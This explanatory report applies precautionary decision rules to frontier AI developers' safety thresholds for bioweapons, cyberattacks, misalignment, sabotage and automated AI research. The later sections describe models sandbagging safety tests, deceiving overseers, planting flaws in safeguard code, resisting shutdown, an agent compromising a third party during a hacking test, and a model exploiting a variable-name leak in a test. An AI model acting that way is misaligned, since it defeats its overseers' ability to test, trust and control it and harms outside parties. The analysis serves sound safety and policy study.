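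### A hold, with and without an answer

The developer in the worked example could also hold the model back while researchers study the disputed route to harm. Suppose the hold and the study together cost 30, and no harm can occur before release. If the study settles the question, the developer takes the measure only if it is needed. The table also includes the case where the study fails and the developer then takes the measure anyway.

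| Option | Expected loss if probability is 0.001 | Expected loss if probability is 0.2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without the measure | 10 | 2,000 | 800 |
| Release with the measure | 205 | 1,200 | 195 |
| Hold, conclusive study | 40 | 1,230 | 30 |
| Hold, inconclusive study, then the measure | 235 | 1,230 | 225 |

A conclusive study limits regret to 30 whichever side is right, so the hold is clearly the best choice under minimax regret. Γ-maximin ranks options only by their worst case. If the probability is 0.2, the developer will need the measure anyway, so the hold only adds 30 to the loss. Both rules deserve the name "precautionary", but they disagree about whether to pause for a study.

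If the study is inconclusive, the developer has spent 30 and faces the same choice as before. The largest regret from taking the measure is now 225, compared with 195 at the start. The largest regret from releasing the model without the measure is 830. If the developer could have known that the study would fail, it should have skipped the hold and taken the measure at once.

Developers usually don't know in advance whether the study will succeed, so the decision depends on the chance, s, that it will. Suppose the developer will take the measure if the study fails. If the sceptics are right, the average regret from holding is 30 + (1 − s) × 195, which is less than 195 when s is more than about 15%. If they are wrong, the regret is 30 whatever the study's result. Even a study that will probably fail can therefore be worth waiting for, provided the hold itself adds little regret.

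Repeated holds are harder to justify. Six inconclusive rounds would cost 180, and a seventh would bring the total to 210, more than the 195 the developer would waste on an unnecessary measure. But a study is useful if it brings both estimates to the same side of the 4% break-even point. If the higher estimate fell from 0.2 to 0.03, the developer could release the model without the measure, even if researchers still disagreed about the route.

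These results assume the developer can still withhold the model. Once it has published the weights, it cannot recall every copy, so a later hold would not restore that option. Competition also makes an early hold less likely. Gollier and Treich (2003) argue that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy. In this example, the developer would pay the whole 30, while its rivals could read the study for free.

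### Do precautionary rules forbid everything?

The best-known objection comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues in *Precautions & nature* that the strongest forms of the precautionary principle are incoherent. Suppose a rule required regulation whenever an activity posed a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence was speculative and the cost was high. Regulation can pose such risks too. Banning a drug may leave patients untreated, and holding back an AI model may delay tools for defending against cyberattacks. The rule would then prohibit both the activity and the regulation, leaving no permissible choice.

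The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two replies. First, most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, so ordinary side effects don't trigger them. Second, the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel found that in supposed cases of excessive precaution, authorities had often imposed no regulation. When they did regulate, the measures were mostly limited and easy to reverse, such as a US warning label on products containing saccharin.

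Alessandra Arcuri adds in *Reconstructing Precaution, Deconstructing Misconceptions* (2007) that a moderate principle encourages learning and does not bring technology to a halt.

Sunstein's paralysis objection works against a rule that looks at only one side of the choice. It is a good reason to count the risks of a precaution, but a poor reason to reject all precautionary rules, because minimax regret compares both sides and can include those risks. Suppose the measure in the worked example has a 1% chance of causing a separate harm of 10,000. This adds 100 to its expected loss whichever side is right about the original danger. The largest regret from taking the measure rises to 295, while the largest regret from going without it falls to 700. The developer should still take the measure, but the answer would change if the added expected loss went above about 300.

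### The incoherence theorems

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, made a more formal objection by proving that several versions of the principle conflict with other conditions that a reasonable decision rule should meet. His second, stronger theorem starts from a deliberately weak version. In that version, if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to cause a fatal outcome, and the fatal outcomes are equally bad and have non-negligible probabilities, people should prefer the other act.

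The theorem combines this with three more conditions. Two are standard. Preferences must form a complete and consistent ranking, and nobody should prefer an act to an alternative that does at least as well in every case. Under the third, which Peterson calls the Archimedean condition, a lower chance of a fatal outcome can exactly make up for worse odds among the nonfatal ones. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) illustrates it with a gamble that has an equal chance of gaining 10, gaining 5, losing 5 or losing 10. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the gain of 10 to the gain of 5 makes the gamble worse, and moving ten points from the loss of 10 to the loss of 5 exactly makes up for this.

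Boyer-Kassem rejects the conclusion because the theorem requires a list of every possible outcome, whereas many writers think precaution matters most when no such list exists. He also objects that the Archimedean condition assumes ordinary gains can compensate for a greater chance of catastrophe, which believers in Peterson's version of the principle deny.

The third ground is that Peterson's formula considers only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. Boyer-Kassem imagines a leaking nuclear plant and two ways to repair it. Suppose, with invented figures, that one repair would kill the team in a single scenario with a probability of 10%, and the other would kill them in any of five scenarios with a probability of 4% each. The first repair is safer because its total risk is 10%, compared with 20% for the second. Peterson's formula compares 10% with 4% and so favours the second, which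 no sensible advocate of precaution would accept.

Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, later strengthened the theorem against some of these replies by dropping one of Peterson's conditions and weakening another. He also considered two ways to make the principle less absolute. If it ignores small differences in catastrophic risk, someone who follows it may prefer X to Y and Y to Z without preferring X to Z. If it instead ignores catastrophic risks below a certain level, the ranking stays consistent, but a regulator can no longer judge policies separately, because approving products one at a time might let through many small risks that together exceed the limit.

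Stewart goes further and does without a complete ranking of options or outcomes. His version also covers only acts with a single catastrophic outcome each, so the nuclear example does not affect it. He needs just one pair of options to produce a contradiction, provided that the option sufficiently more likely to cause a catastrophe is still acceptable. Anyone who allows a single such trade-off must therefore give up Peterson's version of the principle as a rule without exceptions. Stewart's answer to Boyer-Kassem's first objection is less decisive. He allows the list of outcomes to be provisional and vague, but doubts that the principle has any interesting use without such a list.

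These results show that anyone who allows some trade-offs cannot also strictly ban accepting a greater chance of catastrophe. They do not rule out Γ-maximin or minimax regret, which weigh costs against dangers from the start and so violate Peterson's version in some cases. Stewart himself suggests a two-step rule. The decision-maker first keeps only the options that are best under at least one admissible probability, then uses Γ-maximin to choose among them. Under this rule, the developer in the worked example takes the measure at once.

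Peterson, for his part, would keep precaution as a guide to what decision-makers should believe, according to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*.

### Can expected utility cover both cases?

A Bayesian may doubt that precaution needs its own decision rules. Vlek's *A Precautionary-Principled Approach Towards Uncertain Risks* cites a criticism by the political scientist Giandomenico Majone, who argued that uncertainty is a matter of degree. It therefore seems odd to change methods at some point along the scale. The alternative is to weight each scientific view and average over them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that expected utility already allows for risk aversion, because it can count each further unit of loss as worse than the one before.

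This approach works well in the worked example. Let w be the weight on the view that the probability of harm is 0.2. The expected loss is 10 + 1,990w without the measure and 205 + 995w with it, so the measure reduces expected loss when w exceeds about 19.6%. If both views get equal weight, the expected loss is 1,005 without the measure and 702.5 with it. A hold with a conclusive study reduces it further to 635, including the loss from the hold itself, so the value of waiting is 67.5. The Bayesian therefore chooses a hold using only the method that works for caution.

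The difficulty is choosing the weights. If each view gets equal weight because nobody knows better, the answer depends on how one counts the views. If the sceptics had five separate theories of why the harm cannot arise, the opposing view would get a weight of one-sixth (16.7%), and the measure would no longer be worthwhile, even though the evidence was the same. Hansson calls this kind of error the "tuxedo fallacy", treating the real world as if its odds were as well known as a casino's.

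Defenders of imprecise probability would keep the whole range of reasonable weights. If informed people put w anywhere between 10% and 60%, the evidence does not determine whether the measure is worth taking, and a single average would hide that. The Bayesian can answer that the developer still has to choose. Minimizing expected loss favors the measure only if w is above 19.6%, so a developer who takes it is acting as if w were above that threshold and might as well state the weight explicitly.

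The two sides can often agree on what to do. With a conclusive study, the hold has the lowest expected loss for every w from about 4% to 85%, so anyone whose range of weights falls within those limits can recommend it without choosing a single weight. The disagreement returns if the study fails, because the developer must then decide on the measure, and the reasonable weights lie on both sides of 19.6%.

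## Thresholds for biological, chemical and cyber misuse

A misuse threshold concerns what a malicious person could do with a model's help. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have them for cyberattacks. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is 3.4, which took effect in July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI was still applying version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), from April 2025, when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It had announced a revision two weeks earlier in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

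### Known weapons in the hands of novices

All three developers have a threshold for models that help people without much expertise or money to make dangerous weapons.

| Developer | What the model can do at the threshold | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential | Filters that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, protection of the weights |
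| OpenAI ("High") | Give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered | Misuse safeguards before release, security controls during development |
| Google DeepMind ("uplift level 1") | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI | Misuse safeguards backed by a written safety case, "security level 2+" |

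Google DeepMind's threshold also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. Its security level is the second on a scale from the think tank RAND, with extra protection against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind measure uplift against a past baseline, so a model does not drop back below the threshold when rival chatbots start giving the same help. They consider rival models later, when deciding which safeguards are enough. Google DeepMind may accept a release partly because a similar public model has weaker safeguards. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in that situation only if it announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

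Thresholds for biological, chemical and cyber misuse are cases for caution. Terrorists have already used chemical weapons: the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. How much a chatbot would help others do the same is still an open question.

OpenAI's working hypothesis is that laboratory skill is one of the main bottlenecks, especially tacit knowledge gained at the bench, so its tests concentrate on troubleshooting experiments. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results of four of these tests. The cut-off is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, except in the tacit-knowledge test, where it is the experts' consensus score.

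| Test | Cut-off | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because a model trained to decline dangerous questions may know more than it shows. This makes the score an upper bound, and the tacit-knowledge result would not pass its cut-off without the adjustment. Three of the four results passed their cut-offs, so OpenAI concluded that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High". It has treated models this way in biology since ChatGPT agent in July 2025. By the classification test, this reasoning is cautionary, even though OpenAI calls it precautionary. The evidence is also weaker than three passes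 out of four would suggest, because OpenAI suspects that two of the three passing tests no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones, and may retire them.

Anthropic no longer fixes its tests in advance, and says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In practice, it treats its strongest models as having crossed this one and maintains what it calls ASL-3 protections, which it first activated for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. These protections can be severe enough to block almost all biology queries, as they did when Claude Fable 5 launched. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic did this because malicious users can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

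Bioweapon filters have also had gaps. Anthropic's were missing from contractors' traffic for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on the company's August 2026 risk report. The added danger was probably modest, because contractors are a much smaller group than the public and better known to the company, but estimates of how much a safeguard reduces risk assume that it is running.

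### What happens when novices try

The best evidence on whether chatbots help novices in the laboratory comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices practical tasks that together modelled a standard virology workflow. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use language models available in mid-2025.

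Only about 5.2% of the people with language models completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference well within chance. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, though this difference was just short of statistical significance. When the tasks were pooled, the models made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

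That interval runs from a slight decrease to more than a doubling. Only nine people completed the workflow, so the trial could easily have missed a twofold effect. The models are also more than a year old, and the participants were not building a weapon and had no terrorist group supporting them. For a developer deciding whether to keep its safeguards, the result is a reason to lower the estimate of uplift somewhat, but it does not come close to ruling uplift out. OpenAI says further laboratory studies may change its conclusion about Astra.

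The results are very different for work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert score.

Together, the two studies show why even novice uplift could count as a matter of scientific uncertainty under Aven's prediction-model criterion. Predicting the consequences of releasing a model would require using its test scores to estimate success in the laboratory, then estimating how many people would try and how many deaths would result. The first step already fails, because models that outscore virologists on written tests made no clear difference in the laboratory, and nobody has an accepted account of when that will change.

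Under the existence criterion, this is still a case for caution. The practical advice is much the same on either reading, because more trials with newer models would reduce the doubt.

### Weapons nobody has made

Anthropic has a second threshold for new chemical and biological weapons with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. Anthropic asks whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would require one of a small number of world-leading specialists if the best AI models were still those of 2023. The policy's notes describe a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes, and put the number of specialists in the hundreds.

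OpenAI's counterpart is its Critical level for biology. A model reaches this level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the most serious category used by the US Centers for Disease Control. A model also qualifies if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. For a regulated agent, the second criterion is a case for caution, since the agent's dangers are known. Google DeepMind has no separate threshold for novel weapons.

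Designing a new agent is closer to a case for precaution. There is no established case of a team deliberately designing an agent that caused harm on the scale of COVID-19, though natural pathogens have caused pandemics and states have run weapons programmes. Scientists have not settled whether a team could design such an agent, or whether a lack of expert knowledge is what prevents it. There are grounds for concern, including a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies, quoted by Anthropic, that advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats". That assessment is more than conjecture, but it is not the scientific evaluation that the European Commission would want before invoking precaution.

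The tests reflect the difference. OpenAI can set its cut-offs for novices by giving the same questions to experts. For the Critical level it uses four prediction tasks in which the model forecasts the results of real experiments, none of which involves making a dangerous agent. OpenAI acknowledges that setting cut-offs for the three newest tasks is difficult, and bases them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra missed all four:

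- predicting how well variants of a harmless virus shell assemble: 0.528, against a cut-off of 0.600;
- predicting how mutations change the function of a human protein: 0.40, against 0.60;
- ranking how well proteins from bat coronaviruses get into cells: 0.45, against 0.75;
- forecasting mutations in a virus that infects bacteria: 12.58, against 9.40, where lower is better.

On the first task, Astra did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are decent evidence that the model lacks the skills tested, but weaker evidence that it could not help design a weapon, because that inference depends on how much those skills matter for designing one. OpenAI plans to refine the tests and cover other routes. It is also retiring two older tests. In one of them, some early versions of a model had worked out a hidden detail of the task from a variable name.

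MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, finds that Anthropic's judgement rests mostly on exercises in which experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. The model fell short on strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. Anthropic had judged the earlier Mythos 5 to be below the threshold, but called that judgement "much less clear" than for previous models and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company reached the same verdict on Claude Fable 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

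The threshold's wording makes the judgement harder. Anthropic revised it in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new version covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts and omits other ways it might help. This is a serious problem for a precautionary threshold, because the revised wording rests on the assumption that expertise is the main barrier, and researchers don't know whether it is. If the main barrier is something else, a model could remove it without crossing the threshold.

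If a model gets a Critical result in biology, OpenAI would halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. Anthropic's own plan is milder. It would extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of request, identify the most worrying routes to misuse and advise policymakers on detecting them early. Early detection suits a poorly understood hazard, and the European Environment Agency similarly recommends long-term monitoring when impacts are unknown. Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including security at roughly the fourth level of RAND's scale, but it does not commit to meeting that standard unilaterally.

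### How early the warnings come

In its first policy, Anthropic tried to quantify its safety margin as a sixfold buffer in how far a model could be scaled up before reaching the danger point. It dropped the figure in October 2024. One set of tests had not been designed to establish the buffer, and the company concluded that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. Since then it has relied on informal estimates of how further scaling and research will affect results.

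Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to flag models that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress is faster than expected, the company can test more often or move an alert threshold. It can also move one when a model triggers the alert but still seems far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. This is sensible if the original threshold was badly placed, but a developer under commercial pressure could use the same freedom to move a threshold just so that its model no longer triggers it.

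Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added a lower "tracked" level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this level when it creates a material risk of attacks that cause significant but not severe harm. Proportionate safeguards can therefore begin earlier. The framework has no tracked level for cyberattacks.

OpenAI begins work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. Its experience with hacking shows that the warning can be short, and that a buffer based on the pace of earlier models would have been far too small. In a capture-the-flag exercise, which involves breaking into a system to find hidden text, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*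 (2025). In December, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach its High level for cybersecurity. It released the first model it treated as High two months later, and its first Critical one in September 2026.

### Cyberattacks

At OpenAI's High level, a model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks. It might run whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. At the Critical level, it can do one of two things:

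- find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help;
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

Google DeepMind has one cyber threshold, for models that help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Anthropic's policy has none, although the company tests its models' hacking skills. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own to need one, but finds the omission odd.

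In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI explained that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could introduce "unprecedented new pathways". For new biological agents, High corresponds fairly well to caution and Critical to precaution. For cyberattacks, both levels are cases for caution. Skilled people already find zero-days and use them to break into important systems, so a model that did the same without help would be new but would follow an existing route to harm.

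OpenAI has unusually direct evidence for placing Astra at the Critical level. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it may have seen some of the flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from more recent ones. Astra used two zero-days of its own during that test. Specialists then gave the model a browser and an operating system to attack in a laboratory and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke through the browser's defences after 29 hours. That browser version lacked some of the protections in the public release, so the specialists asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

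The security company Irregular, an outside tester, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor. Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These results leave some uncertainty about whether Astra can attack "many" hardened systems. OpenAI was right not to wait for more certainty, since it would have learned more from another few months of testing about the model's exact limits than about whether the model needed protection.

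The safeguards combine refusal training, filters, monitoring and restricted access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into harmful hacking, up from 59% for its predecessor. The other safeguards matter because the model did not refuse the remaining 8.5%, and a determined attacker can keep trying.

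Google DeepMind recommends the same security level for cyber models as for its weapons threshold, but for different reasons. It considers some weapons very difficult to defend against. For cyberattacks, it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage if someone steals a model, so it judges that the benefits of stronger security would probably not justify the burden on innovation. This is ordinary cautionary reasoning, which weighs the drawbacks of a measure against the expected harm. OpenAI is less confident in the defenders and warns that automation could upset the current balance between attack and defence. Nobody has an accurate model of that balance, so Aven's criterion would make the cyber case precautionary as well.

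### Attacks that have already happened

Unlike novel weapons, cyberattacks that use AI have already been documented. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent in a data-theft and extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. That November, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation against about 30 targets by a group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The company estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. The output of Claude, Anthropic's model, also included supposedly stolen login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

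In 2026, agents that OpenAI was running through a hacking test compromised the systems of a third party, the AI platform Hugging Face, without a malicious user being involved.

These cases show that AI can take part in real attacks, but they are much weaker evidence of how much harm it causes. None is known to have come near OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. There was also no comparison group, and a state-backed team that breaks into a few organisations with Claude might have broken into as many without it, only more slowly. Companies also see misuse of their own services more easily than misuse of models that people run on their own machines.

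Openly released models are also harder to protect, because a developer cannot filter requests that never reach its servers. With Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot instead tried removing cyberattack material from the training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model had scored 33%.

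Moonshot took a middle course between withholding the model and releasing it unchanged, accepting some loss of ability to reduce a known risk. It is hard to say how much the risk fell. The model's failure rate on the test doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, which may matter if the tasks it could no longer do were the most dangerous ones. But the new model was still far better at hacking than the old one, and a lower test score does not necessarily mean less harm. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so anyone can now train the missing material back in.

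## Thresholds for misaligned models and automated AI research

Developers set thresholds for misuse, which requires a person who wants to do harm, and for two hazards that do not. A misaligned model, which has aims its developers did not intend, might sabotage the company that built it. AI that does AI research might speed up progress so much that people could no longer keep track of the dangers. Neither hazard has caused a catastrophe, so developers have had to base these thresholds on theories of how the harm might arise.

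### What gets onto OpenAI's list

OpenAI applies five criteria when it decides what its Preparedness Framework should cover. A capability becomes a tracked category, with thresholds and required safeguards, if the risk it creates is:

- plausible, so that OpenAI can identify a causal route from the capability to severe harm;
- measurable, so that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm;
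- severe, with casualties in the thousands or comparable economic damage;
- net new, in that nobody could produce the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable, in that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to put it right.

Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement meet all five criteria. OpenAI lists other capabilities that could contribute to severe harm as research categories. For these, it commits only to studying how the harm might happen, improving the tests and sharing summaries of its findings where it can. It also names a possible response to each research category.

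| Research category | What the model could do | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, with no human directing it | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in any tracked category |
| Sandbagging | Behave differently in safety tests than in real use | Find a way of testing that overcomes this, or assume a conservative upper bound |
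| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources | Turn it into a tracked category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive its overseers, collude with them or plant flaws in safeguard code | Require safeguards that withstand this behaviour if the model is High or Critical in any tracked category |
| Nuclear and radiological | Help someone create a radiological threat, or create or speed up a nuclear one, without detection | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

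OpenAI says it leaves some capabilities on the research list because they need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, and others because they cause no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards it relies on elsewhere. For long-range autonomy and replication, it says that its accounts of the threat are not yet mature enough for the scrutiny that tracked categories receive. For nuclear weapons, it says that much of the relevant knowledge is secret, so nobody can study the risk fully outside a classified setting.

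The research list therefore covers two kinds of uncertainty. Nuclear weapons are an established hazard, but OpenAI lacks access to the information it would need for a good test, so they are a case for caution. Replication is a case for precaution because it is unsettled whether a model could keep itself running against human opposition and cause a catastrophe.

### Does measurability shut out precaution?

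The plausibility criterion suits precaution well, since chemists had a plausible route to harm for CFCs in 1974. The measurability criterion is much harder to meet for an unsettled hazard, because a developer must already know a good deal about how the harm arises to know that a test closely tracks the potential for it. Sandbagging is the extreme case, since a model that hides its abilities makes the test unreliable. The measurability criterion therefore tends to remove the least understood hazards from the main list, although people devised the precautionary principle for such hazards.

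The criterion does not exclude every hazard without precedent. OpenAI tracks self-improvement even though no AI system has set off a runaway acceleration in research. It considers the risk plausible, new and possibly irremediable, because capabilities might advance so quickly that nobody could predict the consequences. A company can also measure how fast its own research is progressing. The criterion mainly excludes hazards that depend on a model's hidden inclinations. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that harms which have never occurred may still call for significant safeguards.

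The criterion has some merit. Without a usable test, a threshold would either never trigger or trigger on a hunch, and a hunch is a weak basis for halting development, as OpenAI promises to do at the Critical level. Several research categories also re-enter the framework indirectly once a model reaches High in a tracked category. But misalignment then gets serious attention only after the model has become dangerous for some other reason.

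OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework altogether, partly because it thinks the problem needs society-wide solutions. A blog commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that such a framework exists to track risks long before they become problems. The research list only partly resolves this objection, because OpenAI studies the hazards on it but has not said in advance what finding would make it hold back a model.

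### Anthropic's sabotage threshold

Anthropic has written a threshold for sabotage by AI systems, a hazard that OpenAI left on its research list. The threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and conceal what they are doing. Together, these features must make it plausible that the system's sabotage could irreversibly make a future global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to models widely used inside AI companies, because they could interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence used to judge whether a model is safe.

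The system only has to be capable of such sabotage "if directed toward this goal", whether deliberately or by accident. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to show that any model has the goal, which is the point researchers dispute most. It assumes the goal for the purpose of the threshold, and can then check how much access a model has and how well it works unsupervised. This is a practical way to write a precautionary threshold, and it partly avoids OpenAI's difficulty with measurement.

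Once a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that sabotage will not happen. If the risk is "merely plausible" at that stage, the argument can be fairly simple and rely on what the model is unable to do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer would probably need some combination of:

- compartments, restrictions and code review, to limit the opportunities for sabotage;
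- tests showing that the model cannot carry out sabotage unnoticed;
- monitoring or restriction of what the model does inside the company;
- evidence that it is not inclined to deceive or sabotage.

The first requirements are light and apply early, and they increase with the evidence. This is close to the proportionality that the European Commission asks of precautionary measures. But the requirements are a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. It plans to report every three to six months on its models' abilities and inclinations, its monitoring, the overall risk and whether it believes it has crossed the threshold. It expects to keep meeting the recommended standard but does not guarantee this, because future models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

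In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman describes an early attempt at a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The team identified nine pathways to harm and wrote a couple of pages on each, arguing that the risk was low. It ended up defending a few dozen small claims about the model's behaviour and the monitoring around it, rather than three big ones. Small claims are easier for a critic to check, but they cover only the pathways that somebody has thought of.

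Anthropic has also weakened a threshold of this kind, the one for autonomous replication in its 2023 policy. The company later described it as an attempt to have some threshold in place while it developed a better sense of the threats. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that the abilities described in the threshold did not warrant stronger safeguards, and turned it into a checkpoint that prompts more testing. In form, this was a provisional measure that the company reviewed and relaxed, but the policy's changelog records the company's new view without giving the evidence for it.

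### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's other threshold of this type covers AI that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now the company assesses only AI research, which is easier to test and could make every other threat develop faster. It will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation.

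Anthropic uses "dramatic acceleration" to mean double the normal rate of progress. In its example, a developer in a normal year uses three times as much computing power, and better algorithms make each unit of that power three times as productive, so effective scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate fits two normal years into one. Each year's gain multiplies the last, so effective scale grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, or about 44% a month instead of 20%.

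Doubling the rate of progress is more demanding than it may sound. AI can write a better algorithm much sooner than anyone can build a chip factory, so the supply of computing power might still only triple. Algorithms would then have to provide the remaining factor of 27 in the 81-fold increase, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one (3 × 3 × 3). Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

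The doubling must hold against both the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the increase, and that the trend would lead to still greater acceleration. A burst of progress is therefore not enough, since a developer that had just bought twice as many chips might see one without changing how it does research.

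In July 2026 Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools sped up research a great deal while overall progress stayed level or slowed. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the annual scale-up from 9-fold to 3-fold, and AI tools bring it back to 9-fold. The tools have doubled the rate of progress, since a 9-fold increase is two successive 3-fold increases, but overall progress looks normal. Anthropic reasons that the trend may well continue as long as the slowdown offsets the acceleration. That is fair while the shortage lasts, but if it ended and the tools still doubled the rate, the scale-up could jump to 81-fold without any improvement in the tools. Anthropic could still act beforehand, since the threshold covers a doubling that it expects as well as one that it observes. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

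### OpenAI's fivefold speed-up

OpenAI's High level for self-improvement comes much earlier. A model reaches it when its effect, compared with a 2024 baseline, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. At that point OpenAI requires only stronger security, reasoning that AI research may be starting to accelerate and that the larger investments in safety should already be well under way.

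OpenAI defines the Critical level as fully automated AI research and gives two signs of it. The early sign is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The late sign is a generation's worth of model improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024. That pace would have to last for several months.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the late sign comes too late. It estimates that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the threshold triggered. The estimate depends on the length of "several months", which OpenAI doesn't specify. At five times the normal speed, three months would bring 15 months of progress, and seven months would bring about three years' worth. Even 15 months of progress would be enough for new dangers to appear.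 The early sign, a superhuman research scientist, might give more warning, but the threshold includes no test for one.

The post also criticizes OpenAI for releasing GPT-5.5 with outside evaluators for every tracked category except self-improvement. It proposes that OpenAI halt when an independent body finds that a model can complete, half the time, tasks that take a person two months. This threshold would be easier to check, but it would measure something different, since a model might complete long tasks without speeding up research much, or speed up research by completing many short ones.

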